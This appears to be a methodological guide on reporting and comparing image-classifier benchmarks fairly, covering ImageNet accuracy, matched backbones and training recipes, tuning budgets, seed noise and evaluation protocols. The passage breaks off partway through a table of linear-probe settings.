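# How to report and compare image-classifier benchmarks fairly

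## What an accuracy table says and what can move its numbers

An image classifier assigns each picture one class, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car", from a fixed list. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled images split into training and test sets. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first-choice class matches the label. A model that gets c of n test images right has an accuracy of c / n. Some papers give the top-1 error instead, which is 1 minus the accuracy.

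Differences between accuracies are measured in percentage points, or points for short, so 80.3% and 80.0% differ by 0.3 points. Many published rankings depend on differences of about that size. Comparing classifiers fairly mostly means working out what such a difference is evidence of.

### The test images

Most of these comparisons use ImageNet-1k, the image set of a yearly contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they built it. They queried image search engines for each class name in several languages and paid crowd workers to confirm that the object was in the picture. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Every image has exactly one label, even if it shows several ImageNet classes, such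 as a desk, a keyboard and a computer mouse.

Researchers typically evaluate on ImageNet's validation set because the organisers keep the test labels secret, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper behind the VGG networks, already used the validation set as the test set for most of its experiments. An unqualified "ImageNet accuracy" therefore nearly always means accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. One drawback is that researchers may choose their settings on the same images that they use for the final score.

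ImageNet-1k is more than a decade old but is still the usual benchmark for image classifiers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) call top-1 accuracy on its validation set the most universally reported metric in visual recognition, although they judge about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect. The training set is also still in use, and every self-supervised model in *Growing to See* (2026) learned from its 1,281,167 images.

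CIFAR-10 is much smaller. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, exactly 1,000 of them per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, so each class has 100 test images. Researchers also use specialised datasets to test how well a pretrained network transfers to new material. For example, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) tested theirs in *ResNet strikes back* on Flowers-102, which has 6,149 test images, and iNaturalist 2019, which has 3,003.

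The size of the test set determines how many images an accuracy gap represents. A gap of 0.3 percentage points is 150 images on ImageNet-1k, 30 on CIFAR-10 and nine on iNaturalist 2019. These are net figures, so a model that leads by 150 images may have got 2,150 right that its rival got wrong, and 2,000 wrong that its rival got right.

### The models

A backbone is the network that turns an image into features, a list of numbers describing the image. It does not include the final classifier, which picks the class. Two common backbones are ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches.

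In supervised pretraining, the backbone learns to predict class labels that people assigned to the images. Self-supervised pretraining instead creates a task from the images themselves, without those labels. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes several such tasks. In one, the network fills in hidden patches of an image. In another, it learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image, such as a crop and a recoloured version.

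A backbone that has never seen a label cannot name a class, so an accuracy figure for it involves a further stage with labels. Three ways of doing this are common:

- A linear probe leaves the backbone frozen and trains a single linear classifier on its features.
- A kNN probe trains nothing. It finds the k training images whose features are most similar to those of the test image and takes a vote among their labels.
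- Fine-tuning continues the training of the whole backbone, together with a new classifier, on labelled data.

Balestriero and colleagues call the linear probe the most popular evaluation protocol, while *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning as the de facto pipeline. One backbone can therefore have three different top-1 accuracies, and readers need to know which one is in the table.

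### Six readings of one gap

Suppose a paper contains this table. The numbers are invented.

| Method | ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 80.0 |
| New self-supervised method | 80.3 |

Its authors would probably write that self-supervised pretraining now beats supervised pretraining. The two numbers are compatible with that, and with a good deal else:

- The self-supervised objective (the task the backbone trains on) really does lead to better features.
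- The self-supervised model has a larger backbone.
- It had a newer training recipe, meaning the optimiser, schedule, augmentation and so on, while the baseline's number comes from an old paper. Published accuracies for ResNet-50 alone ran from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with a better recipe.
- The authors tried forty learning rates for their own linear probe and gave the baseline the default.
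- The new model had a lucky seed. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, and it fixes the initial weights, the order of the images and the augmentation. One ResNet-50 recipe gave Wightman and colleagues anything from 79.50% to 79.98% over 100 seeds.
- The 50,000 validation images happen to be an easy sample for the new model. Both models faced the same pictures, but another 50,000 of the same kind might have put them in the opposite order.

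Several of these can hold at once, and they can cancel. A better objective with an unlucky seed may show no gap at all.

Published tables have more columns than this one, but the same difficulty remains. In *Unsupervised Training of Vision Transformers with Synthetic Negatives* (2025), the new method, SynBY, reaches 75.2% on a Swin-T backbone, and its baseline, MoBY, reaches 75.0%. Both use the same backbone, so its size cannot explain the gap, but a lead of 0.2 points, or 100 images, could still come from the seed or the sample. The same table lists DINO, another self-supervised method, at 72.5% on DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters against 29 million for Swin-T. Some of SynBY's 2.7-point lead over DINO may well come from the backbone, since the supervised models in the table differ by 1.5 points between the same two architectures.

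### Architecture, training and noise

Wightman and colleagues sort such explanations with a schematic formula:

accuracy(model) = f(A, T, N)

A is the design of the architecture, T is the training setting with its hyperparameters (the values a researcher sets by hand or by search, such as the learning rate), and N is measurement noise. They wrote the formula with supervised networks in mind. For a self-supervised model, T has to cover both stages, so it takes in the pretraining objective, the pretraining images, the recipe, and the probe or fine-tuning that follows. The gap in a table is then

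gap = f(A₁, T₁, N₁) − f(A₂, T₂, N₂).

The invented paper's claim is about one part of T, the objective. To isolate the objective's effect, a researcher has to keep A and the rest of T the same for both models, which is called a matched comparison, and then show that noise alone would be unlikely to produce the gap.

Wightman and colleagues' noise term, N, also includes the overfitting that comes from picking the best of many hyperparameter settings or methods. Trying forty learning rates for the probe affects T, because a well-tuned probe gets higher accuracy from the same features. It also affects N if the tuning used the 50,000 images that give the final score, because part of the winning setting's lead is probably due to chance on those particular images.

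The best training setting for one architecture may not be the best for another, as Wightman and colleagues point out, so even an identical recipe can favour one of the two models. This means f is not a sum of three separate contributions, and subtracting one row from another does not in general isolate the effect of the architecture or the objective.

### A claim about models and a claim about methods

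Suppose that A and T are settled and only the objective differs. A gap of 0.3 points might still support either of two claims:

- this checkpoint is more accurate than that one;
- this training method yields more accurate models than that one.

A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to illustrate the difference between choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one classifier into it and wants that classifier to be as accurate as possible. A company that sells an email program that learns to filter junk mail has to choose a learning algorithm, because the program keeps learning from the messages its user flags.

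Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the distinction a precise form. They work with expected error; in terms of accuracy it comes to the following. The true accuracy of a trained model g is the probability that it classifies a new image X, with label Y, correctly:

acc(g) = P(g(X) = Y).

The true accuracy of a method M, for training sets of a given size, is the average of this quantity over all the models that M might have produced:

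acc(M) = E[acc(g_M)],

where g_M is the model that comes out of one execution of M, and the average runs over the random draw of the training images and over the seed. A test set gives a direct estimate of acc(g). It gives only a single draw from the distribution whose mean is acc(M).

Some invented runs show how the claims can come apart. A self-supervised method, trained three times, gives 80.3%, 79.7% and 79.8%. A supervised method gives 80.0%, 80.1% and 80.0%. If each team had stopped after its first run, the table would have shown a self-supervised lead of 0.3 points, and the self-supervised checkpoint would indeed have been the better one on those images. The means are 79.93% and 80.03%, so the methods stand in the opposite order. (Three runs each would not establish that order either.)

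Which claim matters depends on the reader. Someone about to use a model needs the claim about the checkpoint. A researcher who proposes a new method needs the claim about methods, because they are implicitly promising that it will do well when other people run it, including on other data. Luo and Barber object that people often treat the two claims as interchangeable. For example, a paper might state that logistic regression performs well on a problem and support this with the test score of one fitted model. It is easy to make the same mistake with tables of vision models, because a name such as "DINO" can refer to a training method or to a checkpoint produced with it.

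Different sources of noise affect the two claims. Dietterich lists four: the choice of test images, the choice of training images, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels. He argues that a statistical procedure must consider the size of the test set and the effect of changing it to account for the test images and their labels, and must run the algorithm several times to account for the training images and the internal randomness. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, divide the internal randomness into initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They also add the choice of hyperparameters, which is partly random whether a person or a search program makes it.

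| Source of noise | Claim about two checkpoints | Claim about two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test images, and errors in their labels | Counts | Counts |
| Seed | Does not count: the weights are fixed | Counts |
| Choice of training images | Does not count | Counts |
| Choice of hyperparameters | Counts if someone made it on the test images | Counts |

The middle column matches the case Bouthillier and colleagues describe in which models are supplied ready-made, through a paid interface or in a competition, and only the test data can be varied. The right-hand column involves more sources of variation, and repeated training does not cover all of them. Ten runs per method average out much of the variation due to the seed, but if every run is evaluated on the same 50,000 validation images, the sampling error from those images remains in every result.

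The effect of the training images is even harder to measure, because ImageNet-1k has one training set and nobody collects a fresh one for each run. Luo and Barber prove that a test based only on running a method and observing the results has severely limited power to answer questions about the method's average accuracy, unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. In practice, a claim about methods based on repeated seeds applies only to those methods when trained on ImageNet-1k.

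Training ten linear probes on one frozen self-supervised backbone measures only the random variation from probe training, because all ten share the same pretraining run. Showing that one pretraining method is better than another requires several backbones pretrained with each method.

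## Matching the backbone, the data and the training recipe

A matched comparison starts with a claim that names the factor under study, such as "replacing the labels with a self-supervised objective raises the fine-tuned accuracy of ViT-B/16". Everything except that factor should be the same for both models. Where that is impossible, the paper should state what else differs and by how much.

Researchers who match training recipes must also decide what belongs to each method. DINO, for example, trains on several crops of different sizes from each picture. Researchers can treat this multi-crop scheme as augmentation, which all methods should share, or as part of DINO. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (Yamachui Sitcheu, Fetescu and colleagues, 2026) compared six self-supervised methods on microscope images of cells. It used the same augmentation operations for all six on a given backbone, but kept each method's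 own number and size of crops because it regarded multi-crop as intrinsic to DINO's objective. The opposite choice would also be defensible, but the comparison would then answer a slightly different question.

### What to make equal

| Factor | What should match | What the paper should state |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Architecture, including the exact variant | Full name, such as ResNet-50-D |
| Size and compute | Parameters, operations per image, speed | All three, with the hardware |
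| Patch size and resolution | Number of patches per image | Both values, for training and for testing |
| Pretraining data | The images, and any labels behind the initial weights | Dataset, number of images, starting weights |
| Length of training | Epochs, and passes through the network per image | Both, or total compute |
| Augmentation and regularisation | Operations and their strengths | The full list |
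| Tuning effort | Number of settings tried and the ranges searched | The same for the baseline as for the new method |

Backbones are easy to mismatch, and even small differences between variants can change a score by as much as the typical gap between classifiers. ResNet-50-D, a modified ResNet-50 with the same 25.6 million parameters, scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than the plain version under each of three recipes that Wightman and colleagues tried.

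Different measures of a network's size can disagree. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion arithmetic operations per image, and EfficientNet-B4, another convolutional network, needs 4.2 billion but has only 19.0 million parameters. On the same graphics card, however, ResNet-50 processed 2,537 images per second and EfficientNet-B4 only 561. The two networks look about equal when compared by operations, and EfficientNet-B4 looks smaller when compared by parameters, although it runs 4.5 times slower.

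For a vision transformer, patch size and resolution together determine how many patches the network processes. With square images of side r and patches of side p, the number is

patches = (r / p)².

A model with 16-pixel patches splits a 224×224 image into 14² = 196 patches, while a model with 14-pixel patches splits it into 16² = 256. At equal resolution, the second model therefore processes the image in finer detail and uses more computation. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by testing models with 16-pixel patches on 512×512 images and models with 14-pixel patches on 448×448 images, so that both processed 1,024 patches.

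Equal epochs do not guarantee equal compute either. *Revisiting Cross-View Completion* (Loiseau, Bourmaud and Lepetit, 2026) is about 3D vision, not classification, but its matching is unusually strict. It proposes a pretraining method, Gekko, as an improvement on an earlier one, CroCo. For the comparison, CroCo was retrained from scratch with the same data, augmentation and schedule as Gekko, and the same architecture except for one extra output channel. Gekko cut the average error in matching points between two views from 78.4 to 60.8. However, Gekko runs the network three times on each image pair and CroCo runs it once, so the same schedule involves more computation for Gekko.

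Tuning effort is the factor that papers can most easily leave unmatched without anyone noticing. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two loss functions, cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy, at several learning rates. (Cross-entropy makes the classes compete for one unit of probability. Binary cross-entropy asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class.) These are their top-1 accuracies with the other listed settings fixed:

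| Learning rate | Cross-entropy (%) | Binary cross-entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 77.37 | 78.24 |
| 0.003 | 78.22 | 79.16 |
| 0.005 | 79.18 | 79.85 |

Binary cross-entropy leads in every row, by 0.67 to 0.94 points. But someone who tuned cross-entropy and left binary cross-entropy at 0.002 would compare 79.18% for cross-entropy with 78.24% for binary cross-entropy, and report that cross-entropy leads by 0.94 points.

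### How far the recipe moves a fixed backbone

Changing the whole training recipe affects accuracy much more than changing the learning rate alone, as the history of ResNet-50 shows. All the models in the next table have the same architecture, were trained without extra images, and were tested on 224-pixel images.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet paper | 90 | 75.3 |
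| PyTorch library default | 90 | 76.1 |
| FixRes | 120 | 77.0 |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4 |
| FAMS | 400 | 79.5 |
| A3 | 100 | 78.1 |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8 |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4 |

The last three recipes are by Wightman and colleagues. Longer training explains some of the rise, but A3 runs for only 100 epochs, about as many as the original recipe, and still gains 2.8 points over it. The newer recipes also use larger batches, a different optimiser, a smoothly falling learning rate, and augmentations that blend two training images into one.

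Differences in training recipe can easily hide the effect of a backbone. ResNet-152, which has 60.2 million parameters, reached 78.3% accuracy with the older recipe in PyTorch's model library. That is 2.1 points below ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe, although ResNet-50 is less than half the size. When both use A1, ResNet-152 reaches 82.0%, 1.6 points above ResNet-50.

The same thing happens with a new self-supervised method. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, it brings ResNet-50 to 78.5% (an invented figure). That is 2.4 points above the PyTorch default and 1.9 points below A1. An author who copies the supervised baseline from an old paper is comparing a new objective plus several years of progress in training with an old objective alone, so almost any new method would look good.

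A1's 80.4% is not a permanent standard for ResNet-50 either. Ye, He and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulative Training++*, trained an unchanged ResNet-50 to 80.5% by also supervising randomly chosen parts of the network, and to 81.0% after adding one augmentation method. The practical course is to retrain the supervised baseline with a current recipe and report the strongest published figure for that backbone next to it. If the retrained baseline falls well short of the published figure, something in the setup probably needs fixing before anyone compares the baseline with a new method.

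### The reversal between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

It might seem enough to train both models with one modern recipe. Wightman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of roughly the same size. They put considerable effort into finding a good recipe for each, with 300 epochs and the same batch size in both cases. The best they found for ResNet-50 was A2, and the best for DeiT-S was one they call T2. Then they trained each network with each recipe:

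| ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy (%) | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by 0.3 points under the A2 recipe but trails it by 1.2 under T2. Two research groups could each hold the recipe fixed, which seems to be good practice, and publish opposite conclusions about which architecture is better. Comparing recipes has the same problem, since A2 is 0.7 points better than T2 on ResNet-50 and 0.8 points worse on DeiT-S.

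The size of this effect is the difference between the two gaps:

(79.9 − 79.6) − (79.2 − 80.4) = 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 points.

Statisticians call such a quantity an interaction. It would be zero if switching recipes changed both architectures' accuracy by the same amount. Each cell comes from a single run, but the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.1 points for ResNet-50, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 1.5 points. ResNet-50's 0.3-point lead under A2 is less certain, because that run scored about 0.1 points above the average for its recipe. The lead also disappears on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 test images, where DeiT-S leads under both recipes, by 0.2 and 1.3 points.

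A shared recipe can be unfair because researchers usually tune a recipe on one particular network. A1 was developed on ResNet-50. It also suited the related ResNet-152, but ViT-B reached only 80.4% with it, compared with 81.8% under the DeiT recipe, and EfficientNet-B4 reached only 81.6%, compared with 82.9% in earlier work. Under A1, ViT-B ties with ResNet-50, which has less than a third of its 86.6 million parameters. Wightman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to regularisation, the measures that keep a network from memorising its training images, since deeper and larger networks tend to need more of it. When they strengthened it for ResNet-152, accuracy under A2 rose from 81.8% to 82.4%.

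### Shared recipe, best recipe or equal budget

Using one recipe for both models still takes the least work and keeps the comparison transparent. It is the right design if the claim includes the recipe ("under A2, ResNet-50 is more accurate than DeiT-S"). For a broader claim, the researcher should run the comparison twice, once with a recipe developed for each model, as in the table above. If the same model wins both times, the choice of recipe does not matter for the ranking. If the ranking changes, readers need to see both results.

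Another approach is to give each model the best recipe for it. In the notation of the formula accuracy = f(A, T, N), the best training setting for an architecture A is

T*(A) = the T that maximises f(A, T, N),

and the researcher compares f(A₁, T*(A₁), N₁) with f(A₂, T*(A₂), N₂). For ResNet-50 and DeiT-S the best recipes found gave 79.9% and 80.4%, so DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. This probably comes closest to what most readers want to know. The difficulty is that nobody knows T*. Wightman and colleagues call the full optimisation unrealistic, and what a paper labels "best" is the best setting that its authors happened to find. Authors generally search harder on behalf of their own method.

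An equal tuning budget deals with that last problem. Both methods get the same number of trials, or the same number of hours on the same hardware, and each keeps its best settings. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) did this for the final training stage, using hyperparameter searches of the same size for every backbone. But a method with eight sensitive settings gets less out of twenty trials than a method with two. An established method may also start from defaults that other people spent years improving, and the budget doesn't include that work.

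Defaults can also mislead in the other direction. Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues mostly left method-specific settings at their published values, and DINO did badly with convolutional backbones on their red blood cell images. They say they cannot tell whether the cause is DINO's objective or its default settings, which its developers had tuned on transformers.

An equal tuning budget is usually the best choice for the main result when the claim is about an objective or an architecture, with the number of trials and the search ranges stated for both sides. Running each model under the other's recipe is a useful check on that result. Four runs were enough to show the reversal between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

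### When a factor cannot be made equal

Some differences are part of what is under study. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one image into another and blends their labels in proportion, works well in supervised training. It does not combine easily with most self-supervised objectives, because patches from another image alter the task the network learns from. Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, when they trained networks to recognise developmental defects in microscope images of fish embryos. CutMix raised the accuracy of their four best supervised architectures by 0.4 to 3.1 points, but they left it out of the models they carried forward to the self-supervised comparison.

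Removing an ingredient from both sides makes the recipes equal, but it handicaps the side that could have used it. Readers therefore need the unhandicapped result too, and Lautenschlager and colleagues supply it: their best supervised network reached 92.6% with CutMix, against 89.9% for the best without it. (The two figures belong to different architectures.)

When a factor can take several values, researchers can test more than one. Siméoni and colleagues did this with image resolution when they compared two sets of ConvNeXt models, which are modern convolutional networks. One set was trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a much larger relative of ImageNet-1k, and the other was trained to imitate the features of the self-supervised DINOv3 model. The accuracies below are on ImageNet-ReaL, which has new labels for the ImageNet-1k validation images.

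| ConvNeXt size | Supervised, 256 pixels (%) | DINOv3, 256 pixels (%) | Supervised, 512 pixels (%) | DINOv3, 512 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 87.3 | 86.6 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| Small | 88.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| Base | 89.3 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Large | 89.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

At every model size, the supervised models score higher than the self-supervised DINOv3 models with 256-pixel images and lower with 512-pixel images. Testing only at 512 pixels would have matched the resolutions and put DINOv3 ahead by 4.7 points at the Tiny size. When each model runs at its better resolution, the gaps almost disappear. DINOv3 leads by 0.4 points at the Tiny size and trails by 0.1 to 0.2 points at the others, while using about four times as much computation per image.

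A difference that cannot be removed or varied does less harm if it favours the baseline. Someone who argues for a new objective can give the baseline more epochs, more parameters or more tuning. If the new objective still scores higher, that advantage cannot be the reason. If the difference favours the new method instead, the paper can honestly make only a narrower claim, for instance that the method *and* its larger training set together beat the baseline.

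### Generative and discriminative methods on the same backbone

Differences in backbone have confounded whole lines of interpretation in self-supervised learning. Pretraining tasks can be generative, such as filling in hidden patches, or discriminative, such as matching two altered copies of an image. Generative methods tend to compare better with discriminative ones under fine-tuning than under a linear probe. Researchers attributed this to the objective, supposing that reconstruction yields rich features that a linear classifier cannot exploit. Some studies therefore stopped reporting linear-probe results.

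Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, noticed that generative methods are also newer and more often use transformers. They evaluated 26 self-supervised models, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k with either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16 backbone, and used the same probing and fine-tuning settings for every model. They plotted each model's fine-tuning accuracy against its linear-probe accuracy and fitted a line. A model above the line does better under fine-tuning than its linear-probe accuracy would predict.

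Every ViT model was above the line, whatever its objective. DINO and MoCo-v3, two discriminative methods available on both backbones, were below the line with ResNet-50 and above it with ViT-B/16. Marks and colleagues conclude that the backbone explains most of the performance differences between generative and discriminative methods.

The strongest part of this evidence is the comparison of backbones within DINO and within MoCo-v3, because it holds the method fixed. It shows that changing the backbone can produce the pattern that people had credited to reconstruction. But it covers only two methods, and no generative method appears on both backbones, so the data do not rule out a smaller contribution from reconstruction. The finding also concerns how models perform under fine-tuning relative to probing, so it does not mean that all objectives give equally accurate models on a given backbone.

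### Supervised and self-supervised pretraining once more factors match

Goldblum and colleagues compared publicly available pretrained backbones in more than 1,500 training runs to find which works best. To combine results from tasks with different scales, they converted each result into a standard score, (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the backbones in that setting. Supervised networks performed best overall, led by a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about twenty times as many classes as ImageNet-1k.

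That ranking mixes the effect of the pretraining objective with the effects of the architecture and the data. When Goldblum and colleagues looked only at models with a ViT-Base architecture, the self-supervised ones beat the supervised ones pretrained on ImageNet-1k but lost to those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Whether supervised pretraining did better therefore depended on the amount of labelled data. It also depended on the task. Among models with pretraining sets of similar size, self-supervised and image-text methods did better at classification and retrieval, but supervised backbones were still clearly better at detecting and outlining objects.

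Even the ViT-Base comparison is not fully matched, because the checkpoints came from different groups that had tuned them to different degrees. Goldblum and colleagues call a precise like-for-like comparison infeasible with public models. Such a comparison requires new training runs on both sides, which two studies from late 2026 carried out on smaller and more specialised collections of images.

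The zebrafish study shows how much a retrained baseline can change the conclusion. Lautenschlager and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on the embryo images with SwAV, a self-supervised method, and then trained a small non-linear classifier on the frozen features. It reached 87.1%, the same accuracy as EmbryoNet, the published supervised model for these images. Their own supervised ResNet-50, trained on the same training images, reached 89.9%, which is 2.8 points higher. Part of that gap may come from freezing the backbone, since the supervised network could adapt all its weights to the labels. Lautenschlager and colleagues conclude that self-supervision mostly helps with scarce labels and new laboratory settings, and does little to improve on full supervision.

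The length of pretraining also mattered. The non-linear classifier reached 87.1% after 800 epochs of SwAV but only 85.1% after 200, at which point the deficit would have been 4.8 points.

The same study contains a direct comparison of two ways of pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, with the labels and without them, before using it on the embryos:

| Pretraining on ImageNet-1k | Epochs | Linear probe (%) | Non-linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning with 5% of labels (%) |
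|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100 | 62.0 | 71.1 | 27.1 |
| Self-supervised (SwAV) | 800 | 53.9 | 65.2 | 58.8 |

The backbone and the pretraining images are identical. Supervised pretraining scores higher under both probes, although SwAV was trained for eight times as many epochs. SwAV scores much higher under fine-tuning with few labels. Each figure in the last column is an average over several learning rates, and the supervised average leaves out two of the five runs because they failed to converge, so the column partly reflects how sensitive each backbone is to the learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each backbone might reduce the difference.

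Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues went further by training a supervised baseline for every combination of backbone, starting weights and share of labelled images. They report macro F1, which combines missed and false detections into a score for each class and averages those scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The table below shows their results on images of contacts between immune cells, with all labels available and random starting weights. The third column gives the score of the best of the six self-supervised methods under a linear probe.

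| Backbone | Supervised (macro F1, %) | Best self-supervised (macro F1, %) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 85.7 | −1.3 |
| ConvNeXtV1-T | 80.2 | 87.9 | +7.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 84.8 | 86.7 | +1.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 85.7 | 85.9 | +0.2 |

With a single supervised baseline, the researchers' conclusion would have depended on which row they chose. They would have found a large gain from self-supervision with ConvNeXtV1-T but a small loss with ResNet-50. The starting weights also matter. The ViT-S/16 baseline rises to 89.3% when it starts from supervised ImageNet weights, which is higher than every self-supervised entry in the table.

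The differences somewhat favour self-supervision, because the third column shows the best of six results. The self-supervised models also drew on a collection of more than 2.89 million images, while the supervised baselines could use only the few thousand that experts had labelled. This comparison is fair if the question is what a laboratory gains from its unlabelled images, but it does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The comparison of two ImageNet-1k backbones in the zebrafish study comes closer to doing that.

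### Controlled comparisons and comparisons of the best available systems

Many papers do not attempt a matched comparison, and for some purposes they do not need one. *DINOv3* presents a self-supervised vision transformer with about 7 billion parameters. For each rival, Siméoni and colleagues report the strongest model available and name its architecture in the table. Some of their ImageNet-1k results, from linear probes on frozen backbones, are:

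| Model | Backbone | Trained with | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | ViT-7B/16 | Images only | 88.4 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-g/14 | Images only | 87.3 |
| Web-DINO | ViT-7B/14 | Images only | 85.9 |
| Perception Encoder | ViT-G/14 | Images and text | 89.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-g/16 | Images and text | 89.1 |

This comparison is between the best available systems, so it supports claims about checkpoints. DINOv3 provides the most accurate ImageNet classifier in this group for someone who needs a frozen backbone trained on images alone and can run a model with 7 billion parameters. The competing model's smaller size doesn't invalidate that claim, provided that no larger and better version of that model exists.

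The table does not show why DINOv3 scores 1.1 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3 has a much larger backbone, different training images, a different schedule and a new technique for keeping the features of individual patches from degrading during long training. Any of these could account for the lead. Web-DINO has a backbone of similar size to DINOv3's but scores 2.5 points lower, so size alone cannot explain the gap between those two models, whose data and training recipes also differ.

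Naming the architecture in every row lets readers see these limits. Siméoni and colleagues also list supervised models of up to 22 billion parameters, and note that those figures come from a slightly different evaluation and are not directly comparable.

The smaller DINOv3 models allow a second comparison, between backbones of similar size that see the same number of patches. On ImageNet-ReaL, DINOv3 trails DINOv2 by 0.3 points at the Small size (87.0% against 87.3%), but leads by 0.3 at Base (89.3% against 89.0%) and by 0.5 at Large (90.2% against 89.7%). These results are more informative than the 7-billion-parameter row for a user with a fixed amount of compute. They still aren't a controlled test of the training method, because the smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one. Although they need about as much compute to run as the DINOv2 models, the compute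 needed to produce them is different.

| | Controlled comparison | Best available systems |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | One named factor | Everything that the developers chose to change |
| Baseline | Retrained under matched conditions | Strongest released checkpoint |
| Claim it can support | The factor changes accuracy in this setting | This checkpoint is more accurate than that one |
| Main risk | Conditions that suit one side better | Crediting one ingredient with the whole gap |

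A paper that introduces a method often makes both claims, so it needs both comparisons. Loiseau and colleagues keep the two comparisons separate. When they compare Gekko directly with CroCo, every CroCo result comes from their own retraining. They use released checkpoints in only one table, which compares Gekko's frozen features with those of publicly available backbones of similar or larger size.

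## Fixing the evaluation protocol and the rule for choosing results

An evaluation protocol is the procedure for measuring a pretrained backbone's accuracy. Every model in a comparison needs the same protocol and the same rule for deciding which of several results goes into the table.

### Four ways to get an accuracy from a backbone

The kNN probe in *Growing to See* has four steps:

1. Resize each image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, cut out the central 224×224 pixels and run the backbone on them. Keep the class token, a vector in which a vision transformer summarises the whole image, and scale it to length 1.
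2. Compute the cosine similarity s between the test image's vector and those of all the training images. (It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
3. Let the k most similar training images vote for their own labels, each with a weight proportional to exp(s / 0.07).
4. Predict the class with the largest total.

The exponential gives closer neighbours more weight, so an image with similarity 0.80 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with 0.73. Some researchers instead give all k neighbours an equal vote, as in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026).

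A linear probe computes a score for every class from the feature vector x,

scores = Wx + b,

and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. The class token of a ViT-B has 768 numbers, so with 1,000 classes W contains 768,000 weights.

In full fine-tuning, the backbone's early layers often train at lower learning rates than the later ones. In *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023), each block of a ViT-B trains at 0.65 times the learning rate of the block after it, so the first of the 12 blocks trains at less than 1% of the last block's rate. Few-label fine-tuning follows the same procedure with typically 10% or 1% of the labels. On ImageNet-1k, 1% is about 13 images per class.

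| Protocol | What it rewards | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| kNN probe | Images of one class lie close together | Layer, normalisation, similarity measure, choice of k, vote weights |
| Linear probe | Flat boundaries can separate the classes | Layer, pooling, normalisation, learning-rate search, epochs |
| Full fine-tuning | The weights are a good starting point when labels are plentiful | Epochs, learning-rate search, augmentation, regularisation |
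| Few-label fine-tuning | The weights are a good starting point when labels are scarce | The same, plus the identical labelled images |

Image resolution and cropping must match in all four. Resizing a square image to 256 pixels and then cropping it to 224 discards about 23% of it, whereas Siméoni and colleagues keep the whole square by resizing the shorter side to the final resolution.

### Settings that can change the ranking

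Two papers can both report a "linear probe" and mean rather different things. The probes in *DINOv2* (2023), *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) and three of the papers above differ in their inputs and in the number of settings tried:

| Source | Features | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| *DINOv2* | Class token from the last block or last four, with or without averaged patch features | 52 (13 learning rates × 2 × 2) |
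| Siméoni and colleagues | Class token | 30 (15 learning rates × 2 weight decays) |
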